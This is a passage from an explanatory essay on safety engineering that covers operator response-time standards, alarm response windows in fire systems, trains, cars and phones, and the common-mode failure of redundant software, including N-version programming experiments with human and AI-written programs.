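The American nuclear industry developed its own standard, now called ANSI/ANS-58.8. An early draft, known as N660, gave operators 5 minutes before they had to act in a fairly common event, 10 minutes in an infrequent one and 20 minutes in the rarest and most dangerous. The designer then added at least 45 seconds for each switch or control the operators had to use. If a fairly common event called for three switches, the operators needed at least 7 minutes and 15 seconds. A designer who could not provide that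 much time had to automate the response.

In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (1982), Beare, Crowe and colleagues compared the draft with what operators did in a simulator. They gave ten simulated faults to 24 teams from three electricity companies and recorded how long each team took to make its first significant response. For six of the faults, the table shows the time by which about 95% of teams would be expected to respond.

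| Fault | Draft standard's margin | Time for 95% of teams |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine trip | 5 minutes | 54 seconds |
| Leak in a condenser tube | 5 minutes | 5 minutes 22 seconds |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 5 minutes | 6 minutes 27 seconds |
| Loss of off-site power | 10 minutes | 55 seconds |
| Failure of a main steam relief valve | 10 minutes | 5 minutes 50 seconds |
| Damage to a fuel element | 20 minutes | 22 seconds |

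The teams' response times had little to do with how severe the event was. They responded fastest to fuel damage, which had the longest margin, because the alarm was unmistakable and they knew what to do. They took much longer to respond to the relief valve because someone had to walk to a panel at the back to find out which valve had opened. They took longest over the loss of vacuum, but that time is inflated because the clock started before any alarm sounded. Beare and colleagues called the draft's fixed values "arbitrary" and questioned using different values for different categories.

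The experiment is weaker evidence on whether the margins were too long. Operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and some teams reacted to one fault before its alarm sounded. The teams were also larger than most real crews, and nobody was in danger. Only one of the ten faults was in the most severe category, so the 22-second result is not enough to conclude that 20 minutes is excessive in a real accident.

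Teams that responded quickly also did not always complete every required step. In eight of the faults, the written procedures required operators to use particular controls, and the teams missed 33 of 614 such steps, or 5.4%. Some of the missed steps were minor housekeeping, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 1-in-100 failure rate that NRC assumed in the same year, but it gives no reason to think NRC was too pessimistic. Teams tended to miss more steps in the faults they answered fastest. Beare and colleagues suggested that operators may have relied on memory rather than the procedure in those cases, but they did not record when anyone consulted it.

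Two years later, Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, in *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, criticised the draft for judging operators by time alone. They argued that although too little time may guarantee failure, operators with enough time can still fail. They proposed a computer model that would simulate how operators detect a fault, decide what to do, carry it out and recover from mistakes. It produced a range of completion times with their probabilities, which is much more informative for a designer than a single pass-fail threshold. The model's predictions broadly agreed with records of a real relief-valve failure, but one type of event is a very limited test.

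The first published edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), kept the simpler approach. It set time tests that a design had to pass before its safety analysis could rely on operator action. By 1991, the standard's working group was using newer industry data to check whether the tests or the reasoning behind them needed to change. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from that year, reports that the NRC hoped to use the revised standard to resolve its long-running question about operator actions.

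The American Nuclear Society (ANS) published the revised edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, in 1994. ANS aimed to give operators intervals within the normal range of "empirically valid response times". The revised edition had separate calculations for the time to diagnose a fault and the time to act, and an exception that covered the use of performance data. But its intervals were still minimum values for designers. ANS said they were not meant for estimating how long operators would actually take, or for use in procedures and training.

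The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), goes further, covering how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for manual actions. Its title drops the word "design", which makes sense because validation and tracking continue long after a plant is built. Operators who easily met a time requirement ten years ago may no longer meet it if the plant has since cut staff or added a step to the procedure. According to its list of standards, ANS reaffirmed this edition in October 2024.

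NRC's 2007 guidance on fires, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, shows what a good validation involves. It covers actions outside the control room, such as opening a valve by hand after a fire has damaged its controls. Under the guidance, an action is feasible if people can complete it within the available time. An action that succeeds in one attempt out of three is feasible but not reliable. To be reliable, it must be repeatable by different crews with a high success rate, even when conditions vary. NRC therefore stresses timed demonstrations in which staff carry out as much of the real action as possible, and it counts the time they need to fetch equipment and travel to the valve.

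### Is a fixed figure arbitrary?

The obvious objection to the 30-minute rule is that nobody can explain why the figure is 30 and not 20 or 40. ONR's account of the figure's origin supports this, and so do the simulator results, in which the clarity of the alarm mattered more than the severity of the event. A rule that ignores such differences can make an owner pay for automation that adds little safety.

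It can also give odd results. In the invented fault from the timeline, the last safe moment is minute 40. The operators would probably finish at minute 23, 17 minutes early, but the plan fails because the safety case has to assume they finish at minute 41. In a harder fault, the operators are not ready until minute 31 and the last safe moment is minute 42. They would finish at minute 41, with one minute to spare, and the plan passes. The second plan is plainly more dangerous, and the only protection against it is an inspector who looks at the margin as well as the result, which ONR tells its inspectors to do.

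ONR answers the objection by letting owners argue for a shorter time where there is little to diagnose. Its example is a crane driver, who might be able to respond to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes. The driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, and each is clear from the cab. The right response is always to stop the crane, which makes it safe.

The exception makes the rule easier to defend because it shows that the 30 minutes are there to give people time to work out what is happening and choose a response. If the signal is unambiguous and there is only one possible response, most of that work disappears. ONR's other conditions for a shorter time include no conflicting demands, the necessary equipment to hand and clear feedback that the action has worked. ONR also accepts that owners of simpler facilities may have good reasons not to apply the 30-minute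 rule, but they must justify the decision.

The fixed figure is therefore best understood as a default, with the burden on the owner to justify a shorter period. This is sensible, given HSE's warning that analysts tend to allow too little time. Good evidence from timed trials can support a shorter period, but without it, a cautious round number is safer than a precise, untested estimate.

The supervisor of a petrol tank falls between the crane driver and the reactor operator. The response to a high-level alarm is simple, but the supervisor may be handling several deliveries at once and has to decide whether to trust the gauge. HSE's five minutes would be hard to justify under ONR's conditions if no independent switch backed up the supervisor.

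## What should happen when nobody answers an alarm?

If the supervisor of a petrol tank misses a high-level alarm, the petrol keeps rising until it triggers the independent switch. Many alarms have no such backup, so their designers have to choose how long to wait for a response and what the system should do if none comes. The 30-minute rule for reactors doesn't settle either choice, because it only sets how long a plant must be able to go without operator action. Fire alarms, trains, cars and phones use much shorter waits.

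### Fire alarms

In most American buildings, the alarm has to start sounding within 10 seconds after a detector responds. Rietz (2017), in *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification*, describes the few exceptions in NFPA 72, the National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code. One of them, the positive alarm sequence, is a "trip unless cancelled" design with two time limits. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Alarms & Detection* (2012) gives the steps:

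1. A detector responds, and a signal appears at the control panel.
2. Trained staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge the signal. If they don't, the general alarm sounds at once.
3. If they acknowledge it, they have 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system. If they haven't reset it by then, the general alarm sounds.
4. If another detector responds during those 180 seconds, the general alarm sounds immediately.

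The 15-second limit tests whether anyone is at the panel, since staff can acknowledge the signal without knowing anything about the fire. The 180-second limit tests whether they can find a harmless cause. If the control room is empty, a real alarm is delayed by only 15 seconds, instead of the more than three minutes it would be delayed under a single 195-second limit.

The general alarm sounds unless staff act to stop it. If they get lost on the way to the detector, or find the room full of steam and can't decide what caused it, the building is evacuated. That is the right default in a building where people may need every minute to get out.

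A second detector's response ends the wait because it makes a real fire more likely. Burnt toast can easily set off one detector, but a response from another suggests that smoke is spreading. This evidence is weaker if both detectors could be reacting to the same harmless cause, such as stage fog drifting across a theatre.

NFPA 72 also allows a "presignal" system, in which the first alarm sounds only in a place that always has staff. In one form, a person must decide whether to sound the general alarm, and it does not sound if that person does nothing. Rietz notes that the code sets no limit on how long the decision may take. Both arrangements need approval from the local authority, but Rietz reports that presignal systems are extremely limited in use and receive much more scrutiny.

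A third option, cross-zoning, is two-out-of-two voting applied to smoke detectors. The alarm sounds only after two detectors in the same space have responded, and the code requires designers to place the detectors closer together to compensate. One failed detector is enough to block the alarm, whereas a positive alarm sequence needs only one working detector.

The sequence depends heavily on the staff. NFPA 72 requires "trained personnel" but does not define the term. Rietz expects them to know the building, tell one detector from another and reach an accurate decision within three minutes. The three minutes include the walk, so if a detector is 90 seconds from the panel, staff have only 90 seconds left to look around. A theatre can limit the sequence to performances, when staff are watching the stage, and return to an immediate alarm when the building is empty.

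The U.S. Fire Administration and Rietz give no reason for choosing 15 and 180 seconds, but another delay in the code has a stated reason. The flow switch on a sprinkler pipe can wait up to 90 seconds after water starts flowing before it responds. According to Mahoney (2022), in *The time delay between sprinkler actuation and fire alarm notification*, this prevents nuisance alarms from pressure surges in the water supply. A surge passes by itself, whereas an open sprinkler keeps flowing, so the delay distinguishes them without anyone having to investigate.

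### Train drivers

An alerter is a device in a locomotive cab that checks whether the driver is still attentive. It sounds when the driver has done nothing for a set time, whether or not there is danger on the line. If the driver doesn't respond, it applies the brakes and stops the train. The Federal Railroad Administration (2012), which regulates American railways, made alerters compulsory on many freight locomotives. Since the start of 2017, the requirement has covered every leading locomotive that travels faster than 25 mph (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

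Moving the throttle, sounding the horn or using the brakes can restart the timer, and so can pressing a reset button. The rule sets the interval before the alarm, with a tolerance of 10 seconds either way:

interval in seconds = 2,400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

A driver at 60 mph gets 40 seconds, and one at 30 mph gets 80. The train covers two-thirds of a mile (about 1.1 km) in that time at any speed, so the formula limits how far it can go without any sign that its driver is alert. A distance limit makes more sense than a fixed time because the next signal or train is a certain distance away. The same formula was still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.229.140 Alerters*.

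The formula works badly for slow trains. At 10 mph it would give a driver four minutes. The Association of American Railroads asked for a maximum of about 120 seconds at low speed, and the Federal Railroad Administration agreed to that limit below 20 mph. Its *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012) cites a collision at Red Oak, Iowa, in April 2011, which killed two people. At the time, the train was travelling at about 23 mph and the alerter was about seven seconds from sounding.

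That collision is weak support for the 120-second limit. The regulator acknowledged that neither its formula nor the railways' proposal would have prevented the deaths. It used the accident to show that a few seconds can matter even at low speed, which is true but could justify almost any shorter interval. It also kept the 2,400 figure for faster trains without explaining its source.

Newer locomotives must also show a warning light at least five seconds before the alarm sounds. The rule does not fix the time between the alarm and the braking. Before a train leaves its first terminal, the railway must test the whole sequence by letting the timer run out until the brakes apply. This proof test of the default action would reveal a fault like the disabled switch at Buncefield.

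A driver can also respond to the alarm while asleep. After a collision at Sugar Valley, Georgia, in 1990, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the engineer could have cancelled the alerter in his sleep with a "simple reflex action". After another collision in 1997, the NTSB recommended an alerter that a reflex could not reset. The Federal Railroad Administration says its rule addresses this recommendation, but the rule still allows alerters that can be reset by pressing a button.

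The regulator's better argument is that people are less likely to respond to repeated alarms by reflex. In July 2005, two freight trains met head-on at Anding, Mississippi, killing all four crew members. One train had passed a stop signal, and its leading locomotive had no alerter. An alerter would have sounded four or five times in the four minutes after the train passed the previous signal. The NTSB thought it unlikely that the engineer could have cancelled so many alarms without becoming more alert. This is plausible, but the accident couldn't test it.

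Fire alarm panels have the same weakness. A guard who acknowledges every signal out of habit meets the 15-second limit and lets a real fire burn for up to three more minutes. The three-minute limit makes this less dangerous than the same habit in a train driver, because acknowledging the signal does not cancel the alarm, whereas the driver's press restarts the whole interval.

### Cars that ask the driver to take over

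UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a passenger car steers and controls its own speed while the driver does something else. According to the United Nations treaty record, it entered into force in January 2021. When the driver must take back control, the system issues a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop.

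The car has to keep driving safely while it waits for the driver to take over. It can alert the driver early for an expected motorway exit, but a failing sensor may leave much less time. Stopping is a worse default for a car than for a train, because other drivers do not expect a stationary car in a motorway lane. A shorter wait will cause more of these stops, but a longer one means relying for longer on a system that has just requested a takeover.

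Speed makes this harder. The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), took effect in January 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal-risk manoeuvres. At 130 km/h a car travels 36 metres every second, so it covers 180 metres if the driver hesitates for five seconds.

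Drivers also differ widely in how much time they need. Someone already watching the road only has to take the wheel, while someone watching a film has to look up, work out what the traffic is doing and decide how to steer. A wait based on the median driver's time would be too short for half of all drivers, so the slowest drivers matter much more than the average when choosing how long to wait.

The UNECE regulation helps the slow drivers by requiring the car to suspend any built-in display they were using for other activities as soon as the car issues the demand. A driver who was watching a film then has one less reason to delay looking up. The requirement does not help when the driver is distracted by a book or a handheld phone.

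### Phones and watches that call for help

Some phones and watches call the emergency services for an owner who may be unconscious. According to Apple, an iPhone that detects a severe car crash sounds an alarm and shows an alert for 10 seconds. If the owner doesn't make the call or dismiss the alert, a 30-second countdown begins, with loud whoops, vibration and flashing lights. If the owner hasn't cancelled by the end of the countdown, 40 seconds after the first alarm, the phone makes the call.

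After a hard fall, the Apple Watch taps the wearer's wrist and displays an alert. According to Apple, if the wearer is moving, the watch waits for an answer and never calls for help automatically. If the wearer has been immobile for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown and then calls. Checking for movement is sensible because someone who can move can usually ask for help, but the test is imperfect because a confused or badly injured person may also move.

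Apple's instructions give no reason for any of these times. An earlier version gave 10 seconds for the crash alert and 10 for the countdown, and MacRumors' *Apple Responds to False Crash Detection Report* (February 2023) described the same timing. By the time of the watchOS 11 guide, Apple had lengthened the countdown to 30 seconds, which doubled the total wait.

With the shorter version, dispatch centres near ski resorts had reported more than 20 automated calls a day from skiers' iPhones, according to The Colorado Sun. The communications director of Summit County, Colorado, said the calls had overloaded his centre. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* reports another official's estimate that staff had spent nearly 30 hours on them. Apple sent staff to observe the Summit County centre for a day and said it had already released updates to reduce false calls.

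The problem was partly that skiers never noticed the alert. Android Authority reports that they missed the buzzing and the noise through several layers of clothing. Allowing 40 seconds instead of 20 helps someone who has noticed the alarm and is struggling to reach a pocket, but it does little for a skier who hasn't noticed. A louder or more obvious warning would help that skier more, and the current instructions list flashing lights, which the earlier ones did not.

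### What false alarms do to the response

The false calls from ski slopes took up dispatchers' time and may have made other callers wait, but they barely affected the phones' owners. A company that considers only its customers will therefore tend to choose too short a countdown, because customers benefit from fast rescue while dispatchers handle the false calls. Apple still had a reason to consider the dispatchers, because its feature is useless if they stop believing the calls.

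According to Livermore Fire's *Apple's Crash Detection*, when its dispatchers receive a crash alert from an iPhone, they try to call the number to verify that an accident has happened. This check is reasonable, but it brings back some of the delay that the automatic call was meant to remove. Because an unconscious driver can't pick up, the only safe default when nobody answers is to treat the crash as real.

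Building owners react to false alarms in a similar way. Rietz describes one who wanted the first alarm ignored until a second arrived, and another who wanted the alarm kept silent until the fire department had investigated. He attributes both requests to a lack of trust in the first alarm. He advises repairing an unreliable system, because delays are meant for buildings with a planned response, not as a cure for nuisance alarms.

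In these cases, people added steps or sought delays after false alarms. The cases are reports from particular places, not controlled experiments, so they do not establish how many false alarms it takes before people stop responding, or how much slower they become. They do show clearly enough that false alarms can slow later responses, so a designer has reason to count a false trip as more than a few minutes of lost time.

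### How long should the wait be?

A simple model shows what the length of a response window should depend on. It is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose an alarm is real with probability *p*. A real alarm waits out the whole window of *T* seconds, and each second of delay does an amount of harm *h*. If the alarm is false, people clear it in 60 seconds on average, and the chance that they still haven't cleared it after *T* seconds is e^(−*T*/60). An uncleared false alarm causes a false trip, which costs *c*. Then:

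expected cost = *p* × *h* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × e^(−*T*/60)

The first part is the harm from making real alarms wait, which grows with the window. The second is the cost of false trips, which shrinks as people get more time. The best window ends when one more second would add as much harm as it saves in false trips:

best *T* = 60 × ln[(1 − *p*) × *c* ÷ (60 × *p* × *h*)]

If the figure inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the system should act at once.

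The table compares the best window with a fixed window of 180 seconds. It assumes that 5% of alarms are real and measures harm in false trips, so *c* is 1. A delay of 50 seconds does as much harm as one false trip when *h* is 0.02, as does a delay of 5 seconds when *h* is 0.2. Acting at once would cause an average of 0.95 false trips per alarm in every row, because 95% of alarms are false.

| Harm per second (*h*) | Best window | Expected cost of best window | Expected cost of 180 seconds |
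|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 166 seconds | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 111 seconds | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 69 seconds | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 28 seconds | 0.88 | 1.85 |
| 0.4 | None, act at once | 0.95 | 3.65 |

When harm builds up slowly, a human check avoids most of the cost of false trips, and the exact length of the wait hardly matters. At an *h* of 0.2, even the best window reduces the total cost by only 8% compared with acting at once, and a three-minute window about doubles it. Above about 0.32, no wait is worthwhile. A designer who isn't sure how fast the danger grows should therefore choose a short window or none. The 166-second result is close to the fire code's 180 seconds because of the figures chosen here, so the match is not evidence for the code's limit.

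Under this model, silence should also count as a reason to act, because people tend to clear false alarms. The longer an alarm goes uncleared, the more likely it is to be real. With these figures, the chance that it is real rises from 5% at the start to about 13% after one minute, 28% after two, and 45% at 166 seconds. In the slow-harm case, acting has a lower expected loss than waiting any longer once that chance reaches 45%.

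A second detector can take the alarm past that point at once. Suppose it is 20 times as likely to respond in a real fire as in a false alarm. If it responds at the start of the wait, the chance of a real fire rises from 5% to 51%, and the alarm should sound. If stage fog often reaches both detectors, the second one might be only twice as likely to respond in a real fire. The chance then rises to about 10%, and under the model there would still be two minutes for a check. Ending the wait when a second detector responds is therefore a good rule only if the same false alarm rarely sets off both.

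All this assumes that somebody is checking. If the control room is empty, a lack of response is no evidence of whether there is a fire. Waiting then harms people in real fires without preventing any false alarms, so the best window is zero. The 15-second acknowledgement covers this case by confirming that someone is there before the longer wait begins.

When staff are slower, the best window can be longer or shorter. If they need two minutes on average to clear a false alarm, the best window grows from 166 to 248 seconds in the slow-harm case. But with *h* at 0.2, the best window falls from 28 seconds to zero, because the danger grows too fast for such a slow check to be useful.

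### What the model leaves out

Harm often doesn't build up at a steady rate. A train heading for a red signal causes no harm until it hits another train beyond the signal, when all the harm happens at once. For dangers like this, the window for answering the alarm has to end before the last safe moment, as in the reactor timeline, and avoiding false trips can't justify a longer wait.

In the model, people can also clear some false alarms within the first few seconds, but in a real building someone first has to walk to the detector. If the walk takes 40 seconds, a 28-second window delays every real alarm and clears no false ones. The designer should either sound the alarm at once or allow enough time for someone to get there. But the model also delays every real alarm for the whole window, which makes waiting look somewhat worse than it is, because staff who find a fire can raise the alarm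 early.

Applied literally, the formula sets a longer window for less reliable detectors. If only 1% of alarms are real instead of 5%, the best window in the slow-harm case grows from 166 to 265 seconds, so people in a real fire wait almost 100 seconds longer. Rietz's advice to repair the system is better because it reduces false alarms without making anyone wait.

The most serious omission is that people sometimes cancel a real alarm. If doing so causes as much harm as 100 false trips, then in the slow-harm case the human check stops being worthwhile once staff wrongly cancel about 15% of real alarms. Above that rate, it is better for the system to act at once. Frequent false alarms make such mistakes more likely, because staff who have found nothing wrong 19 times will be tempted to skip the check on the twentieth. A designer who relies on a cancel button should therefore use realistic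 drills to measure how often people press it without checking, before choosing how many seconds to allow.

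## Why is independence harder to achieve in software?

A high-level switch on a petrol tank usually fails because a part jams, corrodes or wears out, which engineers call random failure. Two switches seldom fail this way at the same time, so a second one adds protection. Software does not wear out. A fault in a program is present from the start in every copy, and it causes a failure whenever a certain input arrives. Engineers call this systematic failure. If two controllers run the same program and both receive that input, both fail, so the second controller gives no protection against that fault.

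All software faults are systematic. Hardware can have systematic faults too, such as when someone sets two sensors to the same wrong range. A program normally produces the same output for the same input, so its probability of failure on demand depends on how often the plant will produce an input that triggers a fault. A change in the plant can therefore change that probability even if the program stays the same.

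### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the public record of how the manufacturer developed the software is incomplete.

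Two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, used software to make a hand-operated machine more convenient, but in the Therac-25 software controlled everything. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the manufacturer also removed many of the hardware interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from running in a dangerous state, and made the software check safety instead. The control system was now also the protection system, so one programming mistake could both cause an overdose and prevent the machine from stopping it.

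According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the first safety analysis left out the software, even though safety depended almost entirely on it. When problems began, investigators assumed the hardware was at fault and examined only that. An analyst who thinks of failure only as parts wearing out will easily make this mistake, because software doesn't wear out.

The later repairs included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Like the high switch on the tank, it measures the dangerous quantity directly and does not rely on the program being right. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may look independent on a drawing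 but share the weakness it is supposed to guard against.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Copies of a program share every fault, so one remedy, called N-version programming, is to have several people write the program separately and take a majority vote on the outputs. Its supporters hoped that separate programmers would make different mistakes, so that two versions would rarely fail on the same input. If they were right, several mediocre versions could replace one excellent one. Someone suggested buying the versions from hobbyists by mail order.

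Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that hope. They gave the same specification to nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California. Each student wrote a Pascal program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could consult books but not each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

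Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure when any of a program's 241 outputs for an input differed from the matching output of a trusted reference program. Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The gap is much wider for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Given the failure rates that Knight and Leveson published, if failures were independent, we would expect three or more programs to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs.

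Two programs' failures can match closely. Version 20, from California, failed on all 323 inputs that version 8, from Virginia, failed on. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

Some of the shared mistakes were simple. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson attribute both mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not to the specification, and programmers who work separately can still have the same gaps.

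### The dispute over the experiment

Much of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped invent N-version programming, and from three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming process casual and the program small, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six versions in six languages, in which only one pair among 82 early faults was identical.

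Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team should have compared failures, not faults. Two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and voting depends on the programs' outputs. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

The reply is convincing on independence, and another large experiment supports it. A NASA-led team collected 20 programs from four universities and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The results again rejected independence, although one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in the experiment. The paper on this work, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, starts from the same contrast between wear and design faults. The critics' claim about a better process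 was still open, because nobody had compared shared failures under different ways of developing the same program.

Another objection, which matters more for protection systems, is that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the failed versions agree on it. If they disagree, their disagreement reveals a fault and the system can go to a safe state. Swedish railway signals that ran on two programs, for example, turned red when the programs gave different results. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no answer has also failed, which is true of an aircraft but less true of a petrol tank. However, a protection system often has only two possible answers, trip or don't trip, so two versions that are both wrong must agree.

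Separate versions still help. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a majority vote among three versions failed about 17 times less often than a single version did on average. Based on the experiment's failure counts, the vote would have failed about 640 times less often if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2011) report in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that Airbus flight controls have used diverse software for years, apparently without a critical failure in the systems that use it. That record is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how much of the safety came from the diversity.

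### The same experiment with AI programmers

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs, have made extra versions cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 AI models, each writing the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

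Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification asks for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

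Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is a useful engineering strategy. But most of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the original average. Without that program, the average for a single program would be about 173. From the published figures, about 18 of the 48 programs appear to have failed on the same 419 inputs. A three-program vote fails on those inputs whenever at least two of its programs belong to that group.

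### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by teams that never communicate can still fail together, because some demands are harder than others. Let θ (theta) be the difficulty of a demand, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. The average of θ over all demands is *p*, the probability that a single program fails.

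On any particular demand, separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all demands gives:

chance that both fail = average of θ² = *p*² + variance of θ

The *p*² term is the result under independence, and the variance measures how much demands differ in difficulty. Because a variance cannot be negative, two versions produced this way can never do better than independence, and they match it only if every demand is equally hard.

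Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand, and that neither version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 demand in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1). Both fail on 1 demand in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), a hundred times the 1 in a million expected under independence. In the formula, *p*² contributes 0.000001 and the variance contributes 0.000099. If the first version has failed, the demand must be hard, so the second version has a 10% chance of failing instead of 0.1%.

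The table keeps the reliability of one version the same and changes only how concentrated the difficulty is.

| Share of demands that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard demand | One version fails | Two fail together | Three fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
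| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Testing each version separately cannot distinguish these cases, because each version's failure rate is the same in all of them. An owner who has only those test results cannot tell whether the second version brings a thousandfold improvement or none.

When 1% of demands are hard, the second version helps about as much as it would in the beta-factor model with a β of 10%. The remedies differ, though. An owner can separate the power supplies and maintenance teams of two sensors, but separating two programming teams does not make a hard problem easier for either.

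### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the teams work in similar ways, so the same demands are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If version A comes from one development method and version B from another, each method has its own pattern of difficulty:

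chance that both fail = *p*A × *p*B + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, when the demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that it is then theoretically possible for joint failures to be rarer than they would be under independence.

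Two versions built by different methods might each fail on 10% of the 1% of demands that are hard for its method, and on no others. If the same demands are hard for both methods, both versions fail on 1 demand in 10,000, as before. If half of the hard demands are the same, both fail on 1 in 20,000. If none are, the versions never fail together. Independence would give a rate of 1 in a million, which the versions reach only if the methods share no more than about 1% of their hard demands.

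The difficult part is therefore choosing methods that differ enough. Changing the programming language leaves the geometry of the problem unchanged, which is probably why it did so little to make the AI-written programs independent. Nuclear plants can do better by having one protection channel measure temperature and another measure pressure or flow. The two channels then solve different problems, so an unusual event that causes an error in one calculation may be easy to handle in the other.

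Even when the methods are well chosen, their benefit is hard to quantify. Assessors would need to know the covariance, which they can estimate directly only by observing joint failures, and these should be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that two versions fail together less than once in a million demands, testers would need about three million realistic demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

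### A channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by using two very different channels. Their model was the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so it was required to have a probability of failure on demand of at most 0.001. The secondary system was much simpler and did not depend on software. Its designers might plausibly have claimed that it had no design faults.

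Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The pair fails only if both fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault. This gives an upper limit:

chance that the pair fails ≤ *p*A × *p*B

Here *p*A is still the probability that A fails on a demand, but *p*B is now the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could make it fail dangerously.

Multiplying is valid here, even though it was wrong for two ordinary versions. A's chance of failing varies from one demand to the next, but B is either perfect or imperfect for all of them, so A's failure on a hard demand is no evidence that B has a fault. The limit is also conservative, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. In reality, a simple channel with one obscure fault would still handle most demands.

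The argument requires that each channel can reach the safe state alone, with almost no shared equipment to coordinate them. It also requires "perfect" to mean that B never fails dangerously, which is a stronger claim than that B matches its written specification. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures, which need a separate calculation.

The most difficult condition is that the two probabilities are known. In practice they are estimates, and a doubt about one can spread to the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the reactor, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance, *C*, for the chance that something common to both channels defeats them:

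chance that the pair fails ≤ *C* + *p*A × *p*B

They suggest 0.00001 for *C*, 0.001 for *p*A and 0.01 for *p*B. The total is 0.00002, or 1 failure in 50,000 demands. Half of that comes from *C*, so improving the channels can at most halve the total. If *p*A and *p*B both fell to 0.0001, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

### How could anyone justify the second number?

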